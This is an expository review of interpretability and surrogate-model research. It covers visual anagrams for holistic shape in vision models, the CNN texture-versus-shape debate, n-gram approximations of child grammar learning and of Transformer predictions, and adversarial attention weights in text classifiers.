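If two pictures contain the same pieces in a different order, a model needs the order to tell them apart. Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez made such pairs for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each picture is a 4 × 4 grid of square pieces, and rearranging the pieces of a wolf, for example, produces an elephant. The researchers used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the diffusion model estimated the noise once for "wolf" with the pieces in one order and once for "elephant" with the pieces in the other. The researchers put the elephant estimate back into the wolf's order and added the two estimates, so the picture gradually came to fit both descriptions.

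There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model's Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two pictures in pair i, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are their correct labels, and f gives the model's answer. The term in brackets is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. With C categories, random guessing gets both right with probability 1/C², which is 1/81 or about 1.2% for nine animals. A model that ignored the order of the pieces would score zero, even if it labeled every wolf correctly, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same label.

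A BagNet can still respond to new patches along the seams, so the researchers used BagNets to test whether the seams were enough to find the answer. BagNet-17 got one of the 72 pairs right (1.38%), BagNet-9 got two (2.78%) and BagNet-33 got four (5.5%). Guessing would get about one. ResNet-50 got 12 (16.67%), so it uses the arrangement more than the BagNets do but still fails on most pairs.

The 86 trained models in the study scored from almost zero to near the human level. The best were vision Transformers, or ViTs, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from them. ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of this ability, as two ViTs of the same size (both ViT-B/16) show. One was trained on labelled photographs and the other, SigLIP, on pictures paired with text.

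| Model | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The two models differ by 1.4 points on ImageNet and by 54 on the anagrams. Some of the larger gap may have nothing to do with arrangement. The anagrams look like paintings on a grey background, which may be less familiar to a network trained on ImageNet photographs than to one trained on pictures and text. The models also produce their answers differently, since SigLIP compares the picture with written category names. But these differences would need to have a very large effect to account for 54 points.

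Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism behind high scores. They studied DINOv2-B/14, a ViT trained without labels that scores 61.11% on the anagrams. Their method was a causal intervention, which changes a model's internal state to observe the effect on its output. DINOv2 divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, the researchers let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it, or only from patches farther away. They did not restrict the class token, the extra position whose activations summarise the picture for classification.

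Restricting DINOv2's middle layers to nearby patches sharply lowered the CSS and changed the class token. Restricting them to distant patches made little difference to either. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels was less sensitive to the loss of long-range attention. These results support the view that DINOv2 recognises the anagrams by relating distant parts, mostly in its middle layers. But a patch has at most 12 others within two steps, so the restriction to nearby patches removes nearly all of the 256 patches, while the restriction to distant patches removes only about a dozen. Some of the damage could come from the amount of information lost.

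Comparing activations, without removing anything, supports the same conclusion. In EVA-CLIP G/14, which also scores 77.78%, the early layers represent two pictures as similar if they share pieces. The last layers represent them as similar if they show the same animal, whether or not they share pieces. ResNet-50 never makes this change. Even its final layer represents a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces as more similar than two wolves made from different pieces.

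### Which cue wins in a conflict

Many researchers describe the difference between standard networks and people as one of texture against shape. The description goes back to Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the family that includes VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the BagNets. The researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, in 1,280 pictures covering 16 categories. They then measured what later work calls shape bias:

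shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People's shape bias was 95.9%. ResNet-50's was 22.1%, so it chose the texture in 77.9% of the counted cases. VGG-16's was 17.2%, and AlexNet's was 42.9%.

To test whether the training pictures were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made surface texture useless as a guide to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also trained BagNets on them, with the following top-5 accuracies:

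| Model | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

BagNet-33 is 6.5 points behind ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and 30.1 points behind on repainted ones. The close match on ImageNet therefore depended on the local cues in its images. The table also suggests that a standard network does not always use its extra abilities. The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on the repainted ones, even though the same design can reach 79.0% after suitable training.

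Later studies found problems with the conflict pictures. The method spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, removed the texture from the background and found a robust shape bias in every model they tested. When Doshi and colleagues masked the background, shape bias also rose consistently across their 86 models, although the shapes had not changed.

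The formula can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model identifying the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one identifying them in 80% and 20%. Low rates do occur in practice. When they let CNNs choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, and in most cases they named neither.

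Kim and colleagues built a test that presents shape and texture in separate pictures. They score how highly a model ranks the correct class for each cue, and define texture preference as texture's share of the combined score. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on pictures where the two cues conflict. This suggests that the network can use both cues about equally well when each appears alone. The 0.49 depends partly on the choice of classes, because the researchers picked ten with distinctive shapes and ten others with distinctive textures. It also doesn't show which cue the network would favor if the two conflicted.

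### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, ran a test in which cues did not conflict. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs. The modern ResNet-50 has the same design as the standard one but a newer training recipe, and CLIP is a ViT trained on pictures with text.

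| Cue suppressed | People | Standard ResNet-50 | Modern ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 0.965 | 0.832 | 0.943 | 0.959 |
| Local shape | 0.763 | 0.276 | 0.618 | 0.758 |
| Texture | 0.979 | 0.795 | 0.867 | 0.949 |
| Colour | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were cut into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training considerably reduced the ResNet's reliance on local shape.

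The comparison between cues is less even than it looks in the table, because the manipulations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. Stronger smoothing might have lowered the network's accuracy more. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, accuracy was higher with only shape remaining than with only texture. This supports their conclusion, although traces of the suppressed cues remained in that test too.

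A network that loses 72% of its accuracy when someone rearranges the pieces of a 6 × 6 image grid could still be working like a BagNet. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches would fall entirely inside one. Nearly every patch that a BagNet-33 uses would contain a cut, so the BagNet might lose much of its accuracy too. The anagrams and the altered flankers are better evidence on this point because BagNets were tested on them too.

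### How texture can win and shape still matter

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defends the older view. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on pictures 28 pixels wide. Squares always had a striped texture and circles a dotted one, so either cue was enough to learn the task. The texture covered only the object, which avoids the problem with backgrounds. All the networks did almost perfectly on pictures like those in training. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed the texture and accuracy collapsed. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

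Kayyam concludes that the bias comes from the architecture of CNNs, which builds everything from local features and discards exact positions. The experiment is better evidence for which cue wins than for this explanation. The advantage for texture alone also appeared in a plain network without convolutions, so in these pictures it may partly reflect how easy stripes and dots are to learn. Training clearly matters too, since training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour without changing the mechanism. The anagram results partly support this, because training on repainted pictures barely raised CNNs' Configural Shape Scores. But the two ViTs of the same size differ by 54 points on that score, so architecture can't be the whole explanation for ViTs.

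Kayyam's findings and those of Burgert and colleagues can both be true of the same network. A conflict test shows which cue determines the answer when two cues support different classes, while a suppression test shows how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts the others. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class. Cat fur is worth 3 points for "cat" but 3.5 for "fox", because many foxes have similar fur. A cat's shape is worth 2 points for "cat", and elephant skin is worth 3 for "elephant".

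| Picture | Cat | Fox | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape with cat fur | 5 | 3.5 | 0 | cat |
| Cat shape without texture | 2 | 0 | 0 | cat |
| Cat fur without shape | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | fox |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 2 | 0 | 3 | elephant |

In the last row, where texture and shape conflict, the classifier's output matches the texture. Yet it classifies cats just as well without texture but fails without shape, because shape separates cats from foxes. The same classifier would count as texture-biased in the conflict experiment and reliant on shape in the removal experiment.

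The researchers also use "shape" to mean different things. Kayyam tests networks on pictures with the overall outline of a square or a circle. Burgert and colleagues find the largest effect for local shape, the contours and parts that a fine grid breaks up, and a much smaller effect for global layout. Kayyam argues in the abstract of the position paper *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that apparent shape bias typically reflects such local fragments. So the two sides disagree less about standard CNNs than their titles suggest, since neither finds that these networks depend mainly on global shape.

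Neither position settles whether a ResNet works like a BagNet, because BagNets can also use local shape, and a network biased toward texture could still combine evidence across the whole image.

### Differences between datasets and classes

A network's reliance on shape or texture also varies with its task, which a single figure doesn't show. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of images. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those for everyday photographs, and networks for medical images depended more on colour. This makes sense if networks learn whatever separates their classes. Fields and residential areas, for instance, have characteristic surface patterns but no standard outline.

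The feature-shuffling study by Farahat and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that reliance on spatial arrangement varies in the same way. When they shuffled the patch features during testing, accuracy fell most on sketches, less on ImageNet and least on animal photographs. Shuffling features only among neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so the loss came mainly from the broken layout, not from shuffling itself. With features from 11-pixel patches, every animal class kept at least 61% of its original score, so the wide variation between ImageNet classes does not occur in every photograph dataset.

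The ImageNet classes most sensitive to shuffling were that sensitive only when the features came from small patches. Features from larger patches already contained the arrangement that mattered. Even for sketches, widening the patches beyond 47 pixels (about 4% of the picture's area) improved accuracy little.

Farahat and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each picture that a network could recognise. They repeatedly cropped the picture to three-quarters of its width and height and enlarged the crop to full size, stopping when the network no longer gave the right answer. The network whose top units covered the whole picture recognised smaller crops than the 11-pixel network did, even though it could relate distant parts. It could identify a zebra from its face or its stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed a larger area.

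Enlarging the crops may have exaggerated the difference, since an 11-pixel patch then covers even less of the animal. But the 11-pixel network also learned to recognise smaller crops when the researchers added a second network that could combine its features in their proper positions, but not when they trained the second network on shuffled features. The likely explanation is that standard CNNs use the arrangement of small details to assemble them into medium-sized parts, such as a face, that identify an object on their own. This would also fit the results of Burgert and colleagues, whose standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well with shuffled pieces 75 pixels wide and badly with pieces half that width.

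## N-gram rules and the predictions of language models

An n-gram model predicts the next word of a text from only the last few words, much as a BagNet classifies a photograph without considering how its distant parts relate. Researchers have used n-gram models as surrogates in debates about how children learn grammar and about how Transformers predict text.

### Counting short sequences

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so a bigram has two and a trigram has three. To predict the next token, an n-gram model takes the n − 1 tokens before it and looks up what followed them in the training text:

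P(t | s) = N(s, t) / N(s)

Here s is the context, N(s) is the number of times any token follows it in the training text, and N(s, t) is the number of times that token is t. If "the dog" occurs 200 times and "barked" comes next 30 times, a trigram model gives "barked" a probability of 15%.

Longer contexts allow more specific predictions, but many long contexts never occur in the training text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) defines one remedy, back-off, as dropping the oldest token of an unseen context and trying again with the rest. If "neighbour's old dog" never occurs, the model looks for "old dog", then for "dog", and finally uses each token's overall frequency. Another remedy, smoothing, mixes the predictions from contexts of different lengths.

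An n-gram model has no rules of grammar and no record of what a text is about. If it does as well as a child or a Transformer on some test, the test doesn't require either of these.

### A bigram model of English questions

Linguists argued over such a match before anyone built a Transformer. English speakers turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into the question "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" by moving the second "is" to the front. A child who had learned to move the first "is" would say "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" Children apparently don't make this mistake, although they rarely hear questions of this kind. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus.

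Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, challenged this with a bigram model. They trained it on 10,705 utterances by adults to children between 13 and 21 months old, none of which was a question of the disputed kind. They then tested it on 100 pairs of new questions, one correct and one incorrect, and it assigned a higher probability to the correct question in 96 pairs. Their 2003 report, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, had found 95% for a bigram model and 92% for a trigram model. They concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to tell the two forms apart, but left open whether children use it.

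In *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (2008), Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues repeated the experiment, and the model got 87 pairs right. They then worked out where the correct choices came from. One pair was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Only three bigrams in each question can affect the comparison, because the two questions share the rest. The model's probability for a bigram is the average of how often the second word follows the first and how common the second word is overall. The table shows these probabilities for the three bigrams that differ in each question, all multiplied by the same factor.

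| Question | First bigram | Second bigram | Third bigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Incorrect | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

The model compares the questions by multiplying the probabilities in each row. The two values of 0.04 cancel, as do the two of 0.03, so only the probabilities of "who is" and "crying is" affect the comparison. The model gives the correct question about 19 times the probability of the other, entirely because the training text contains "who is".

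Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 correct choices to "who is" or "that is". These bigrams occurred 35 times in the training text, in questions such as "Who is in there?" and statements such as "That is a rose", but never in a relative clause like "who is hungry". The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words to introduce relative clauses. When the researchers gave "who" and "that" a separate label wherever they introduced a relative clause, the model chose correctly in only 18 pairs.

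The researchers also tried other types of question, including Dutch questions with a model trained on Dutch. Ties are pairs in which both versions received the same probability.

| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative "who" and "that" relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
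| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The model did better on the wagon questions than the 35% suggests, since it was right in 35 of the 50 pairs it could decide. It did no better than guessing on the drum questions and was wrong more often than right on the Dutch ones.

The bigram model's 96% still proves that a model can pass the original test without any knowledge of grammar, but Kam and colleagues showed that passing this test is a poor sign of being able to form questions in general. Their relabelling removed the cue the bigram model relied on and left the task intact, as the altered flankers did for the BagNet in the contour experiment. Kam and colleagues did not claim to have settled whether children have innate grammar, because a more powerful statistical learner might succeed where bigrams fail. They recommended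 that anyone who reports such a success also find out what produced it.

### Rules with gaps and wildcards

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) describes the predictions of Transformers with a much larger family of n-gram rules. For each recent token, a rule either keeps it, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. Nguyen modelled these options loosely on attention, which can also give a token weight or ignore it. The wildcard covers cases in which some word must be present but its identity hardly matters.

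A rule turns the context into a pattern, and the training text then supplies the prediction:

R(t) = (number of times the pattern is followed by t) / (number of times the pattern is followed by any token)

One of Nguyen's examples is the context "the tired dog", with "slept" as a possible next token. The counts below are invented.

| Treatment of the three tokens | Pattern | Occurrences | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
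|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep, keep | the tired dog | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Keep, drop, keep | the dog | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Keep, wildcard, keep | the [any token] dog | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The first rule is the most specific but is based on only 20 occurrences. The second leaves out that the dog is tired. The third groups together all dogs described by one word, whether tired, brown or furry.

The rules can look back up to seven tokens. Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules, but this seems to be a slip. The totals for shorter contexts (2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233) include the rules that look back less far, and counting the same way gives 610 for seven tokens.

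For the main experiment, Nguyen trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The test used about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories. At each token, Nguyen compared the Transformer's probabilities with those of every rule and selected the closest rule. The measure of closeness was the variational distance:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

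The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and p and q are the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the Transformer gives "slept" 50%, "barked" 30% and "ran" 20%, while a rule gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. Identical predictions have a distance of 0, and predictions with no token in common have a distance of 1.

The closest rule and the Transformer had the same most probable token 78.0% of the time. Back-off, which always uses the longest context of up to seven tokens that occurs in the training text, agreed with the Transformer 56.7% of the time. Sometimes the closest rule and the Transformer made the same error. In one story, "Roxy loved to" was followed by "climb", but both predicted "play".

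Nguyen also trained a Transformer with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia and reports 68% agreement when rules are selected by the largest difference in the probability of any single token. With variational distance, the measure used for the 78.0% on TinyStories, agreement on Wikipedia was 65.0%, compared with 43.9% for back-off.

Early in training, the TinyStories model's predictions moved closer to those of n-gram rules of every length. They later moved away from those of rules that use four tokens or fewer, but kept moving closer to those of rules that use six or seven. A researcher who compared short rules only with a half-trained model would have overestimated how well those rules described the fully trained one.

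Nguyen also trained five copies of the network on the same stories in different orders. A single n-gram rule usually came close to all five copies' predictions when those predictions were similar, even if the context was rare in the training text, but no one rule could fit them all when they disagreed. The rules therefore work better for predictions that the training text determines than for those that depend on chance differences between training runs.

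### Selection after the fact

Nguyen's procedure needs the Transformer's output to choose which of the hundreds of rules to apply. The rules alone therefore cannot predict the next token of a new story. Back-off can make predictions without the Transformer, so its 56.7% is the fidelity of a standalone surrogate.

Picking the best of many rules for each prediction raises agreement even if none of the rules closely reflects how the Transformer works. Suppose ten independent rules each agree with the Transformer 20% of the time. The chance that all ten disagree is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, so at least one agrees 89% of the time. With twenty such rules, the figure is 99%.

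Nguyen's rules are far from independent, because they all use the same few tokens and the same training text. Nguyen also selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the Transformer's, regardless of whether it had the same top token. Both facts make the inflation smaller than in the invented case. The results for rule sets of different sizes, all selected by variational distance, give some idea of how large the inflation might be.

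| Rules available, up to seven tokens | Number of rules | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off only | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Unbroken contexts of any length | 8 | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Keep or drop each token | 128 | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Keep, drop or replace each token | 610 | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Back-off always uses one of the eight rules in the second row, so the nine-point gap between the first two rows comes entirely from choosing a rule after seeing the Transformer's output. Only some of that gap is inflation, because the longest matching context may have occurred only once, and a sensible procedure that never saw the Transformer's output might also prefer a shorter one. The larger rule sets add new information, such as links between tokens that are not adjacent, but they also add chances to match by luck, and the agreement figures can't separate these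 two effects.

The Wikipedia results suggest that selection matters a good deal. When Nguyen extended the context from three tokens to seven, back-off's agreement rose only from 42.9% to 43.9%. The full rule set's agreement rose from 48.8% to 65.0%, while the number of rules grew from 13 to 610.

Nguyen recognised that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 100%, would always contain a rule with the same top token as the Transformer. Nguyen points out, however, that the average distance to the Transformer's predictions on TinyStories also fell, from 0.466 for back-off to 0.274 for the full rule set. This does exclude the trivial case, since a rule that puts all its probability on one token cannot come close to a Transformer that divides its probability among several. But some fall was certain, because adding rules to a set can never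 increase the distance to the closest one. It would be more convincing to learn from some stories which rule to use in which context, and then test those choices on others.

The agreement also hardly changed as the networks improved. Nguyen trained Transformers with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters for one pass each over TinyStories. From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy at predicting the actual next token rose from 63.2% to 66.9%, but agreement with the closest rule rose only from 77.9% to 78.2%.

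Nguyen claims only to describe the predictions, not to explain them. In Nguyen's sense, a description requires only that some rule fits each prediction after it is made, while an explanation would give reasons why a particular rule fits and say in advance when it will. The distinction matters because choosing the rule may be harder than applying it. To work out that "tired" matters in one sentence and that any adjective would do in another, a network might need the knowledge of grammar and meaning that n-gram rules lack. This could be true even if the closest rule matched every prediction perfectly. Nguyen also thought it clear in 2024 that the leading models went well beyond such rules, for instance when asked for a rhyming poem about mathematics.

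### One formula for all words

A surrogate that uses the same formula for every word avoids the selection problem. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) fitted such formulas to 1,418 snapshots of language models taken during training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two designs other than the Transformer. Each formula predicts the log probability that a model gives the actual next word, using a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability under a 5-gram model with back-off, and its similarity to the words before it, measured with static word vectors.

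The formulas fitted best early in training, when they accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. That share then declined, but after the first few steps of training it was never less than half. The fit was almost the same on words that the researchers had not used to set the weights, so it does not come from tailoring the formula to each case. As in Nguyen's experiment, the models first resembled n-gram models with short contexts and later those with longer ones.

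The fit declined most in the largest models, when they already outperformed the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the largest models had begun to use more complex cues. The formula explains half of the variation, but this does not prove that the models count n-grams. A word that often follows a phrase in the training text is likely to follow it again, so any good predictor will give it a high probability, whatever its mechanism.

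*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) compared language models' predictions with eye-tracking records of people reading. The models that most resembled n-gram models best predicted how long readers spent on each word. Models that are better at predicting the next word can be worse at predicting reading time. Michaelov and Levy propose that this happens because simple n-gram statistics influence reading time, while advanced Transformers have learned more complex statistics.

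Other researchers have compared how well n-gram models and Transformers predict text, regardless of whether their predictions match. Models that only count sequences predict poorly from long contexts, partly because most long sequences are too rare to count. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger n-gram model, which merges neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree and uses only the tokens in a fixed window. On TinyStories, it predicted much better than the count-based models, and about as well as Transformers given the same context until n reached roughly 8 (seven tokens of context). With longer contexts, up to the limit of n = 32, deep Transformers of the same size predicted better.

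A count-based model's failure to match a Transformer is therefore weak evidence that the Transformer needs a long context, because a better model with the same short window may close the gap. The tree model's shortfall is also hard to interpret. Das and colleagues caution that it may come from imperfect training methods rather than the model's design.

### Looking for n-grams inside the network

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared Transformers with n-gram models and also examined the networks' internals. The study used artificial languages, each generated by a small random automaton, a device that moves between states and emits a symbol at each step. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the network had to predict each next symbol. The test languages were new to the network, so any useful counts had to come from the prompt, whereas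 Nguyen's came from the training text.

The researchers measured the distance between the predictions of a 12-layer Transformer and those of several alternatives over the first 100 symbols of each test prompt. They used the same distance formula as Nguyen.

| Compared with the Transformer | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram predictions | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Attempt to reconstruct the automaton | 0.31 |
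| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

The learned reweighting model uses a small network to combine the symbol frequencies in the prompt, both overall and after the last one and two symbols. The network is trained on the same task as the Transformer, without the Transformer's output, so nobody picks a rule for each symbol afterwards. The Transformer's predictions were closer to those of both n-gram models than to the true probabilities, so the models shared errors as well as correct predictions. A two-layer Transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25).

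To see how a Transformer might compute such predictions, Akyürek and colleagues plotted the attention weights of an eight-layer network trained on the same task. In two early layers, each position attended mostly to the one before it, which lets information about the last two symbols accumulate. A later layer then attended to symbols that had followed the same two symbols earlier in the prompt, which are the symbols an n-gram model would need to count. If the prompt contained "nhX" and now ended in "nh", this layer attended to the X. It did not seem to favour symbols that the automaton had emitted from its current state, which a network reconstructing the automaton might do.

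The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to read n-gram frequencies from the activations. For sequences of two and three symbols, the probes did better on Transformers than on other designs. But probes also did better on Transformers at detecting whether the automaton had been in the same state at two different positions. The Transformer may therefore hold some information about the automaton that a pure n-gram account does not require. Probes cannot show whether the network uses either kind of information, and neither plotting attention nor comparing outputs is a causal intervention.

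Even so, the case for a shared mechanism is stronger here than in Nguyen's study. A fixed surrogate gave similar predictions, including similar errors, and the network contained attention patterns suited to producing them. But the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial languages, where the last few symbols carry much of the useful information.

Akyürek and colleagues then built the same attention pattern into other networks. The predictions of GLA, a recurrent design, had a distance of 0.624 from the true probabilities of the artificial languages. Adding built-in heads that match one, two and three preceding symbols reduced the distance to 0.207, about the same as an ordinary Transformer's 0.203. So n-gram matching is enough to bring a weaker design to the Transformer's level on this task, though GLA could have reached that level by a different route.

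The heads also helped with ordinary English text. When the researchers replaced two standard layers of a 340-million-parameter Transformer language model with layers that contained the built-in heads, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.96 to 15.82. The improvement suggests that the ordinary Transformer had learned to make only partial use of the n-grams in its prompt, because the built-in heads should have made little difference if it already used them fully. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a related design that adds n-gram predictions to a Transformer's input, but takes them from a fixed table of counts.

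## Replaced attention weights in text classifiers

A text classifier with attention gives each word a weight and combines the words in proportion to their weights. People often display the weights as a heatmap over the text and treat the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this practice by replacing the attention weights in trained classifiers, and found that the predictions often changed little. Here the original model is the trained classifier, and the surrogate is the same network with different attention weights. The disputed claim is that the original's prediction depended on the words it weighted most.

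### From weights to a prediction

Most of the classifiers were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries information along. These LSTMs ran through each text in both directions, so the list of numbers they computed for each word, its vector, could depend on every other word too. A small attention component then scored the vectors and turned the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network averaged the vectors using these weights:

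h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

Here hₜ is the vector for word t, αₜ is its weight, and T is the number of words. A final layer turned the average h into a prediction. With two classes, this amounts to averaging the logits that each vector would produce on its own.

Different weights can therefore give the same prediction if the vectors contain similar information. In the invented example below, a network uses three words from a film review to estimate the probability that the review is positive. Either "waste" or "was" has a weight of 0.8, and the other two words have weights of 0.1 each.

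| What each vector depends on | Logits for "waste", "was", "movie" | Probability with most weight on "waste" | Probability with most weight on "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own word only | −6, 0, 0 | 0.8% | 35% |
| All the words | −5, −4.5, −4.6 | 0.7% | 1.0% |

In the second network, the vector for "was" already contains the negative sentiment from "waste", so the classifier's output hardly depends on which of the two words gets the attention weight.

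### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They first compared the weights with two measures: how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews from IMDb, the weights' average rank correlation was 0.37 with the first measure and about 0.30 with the second, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a simpler classifier whose vectors each depended on a single word, the correlation with the first measure was about 0.65.

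They then changed the weights and left the vectors and the final layer alone. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another, a search program looked for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the predicted probabilities within 0.01:

maximise JSD(α′, α), with d(y′, y) ≤ 0.01

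In this simplified version of their formula, α and y are the original weights and prediction, α′ and y′ are the new ones, and d is the variational distance that Nguyen used for n-gram rules. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if no word has weight in both.

One IMDb review included the phrase "what a waste of time". The original classifier put much of its weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

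The same network, with the same vectors, would have rated the review as negative with its attention weight almost anywhere, so the placement of the weight made no real difference to the output. A heatmap shows only that placement, so highlighting "waste" doesn't show that attention to the word caused the rating. Jain and Wallace also point out that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

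The search often found weights that differed from the originals by close to the maximum of 0.69. The main exception was the Diabetes task, in which the classifier had to detect the disease from hospital discharge summaries. When it detected diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with replaced weights. Their first objection was that attention weights are "not a primitive", because a trained component computes them from the word vectors. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and set the weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single prediction. Nobody had shown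 that any network would produce such weights by itself. The search also needed the original model's prediction as a target, so it could not classify a new review on its own, just as Nguyen's procedure could not choose an n-gram rule without the Transformer's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter required an alternative to be a complete working model that computes its own weights for every text.

Their second objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity". If other weights lead to the same prediction, they may provide a second explanation, but the first can still be true. For example, in the contour experiment in vision, a BagNet could classify most of the images by detecting loose ends, but the ResNet did not rely on them.

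Both objections are stronger against the adversarial search than against the shuffling. Shuffling the weights was a causal intervention on the original network, and Jain and Wallace did not choose the shuffled weights to preserve the prediction. If shuffling barely changes an output, the position of the weights mattered little to that output, whether or not another network would produce the shuffled weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the original's attention component might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction might have several valid explanations.

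### Classifiers with uniform weights

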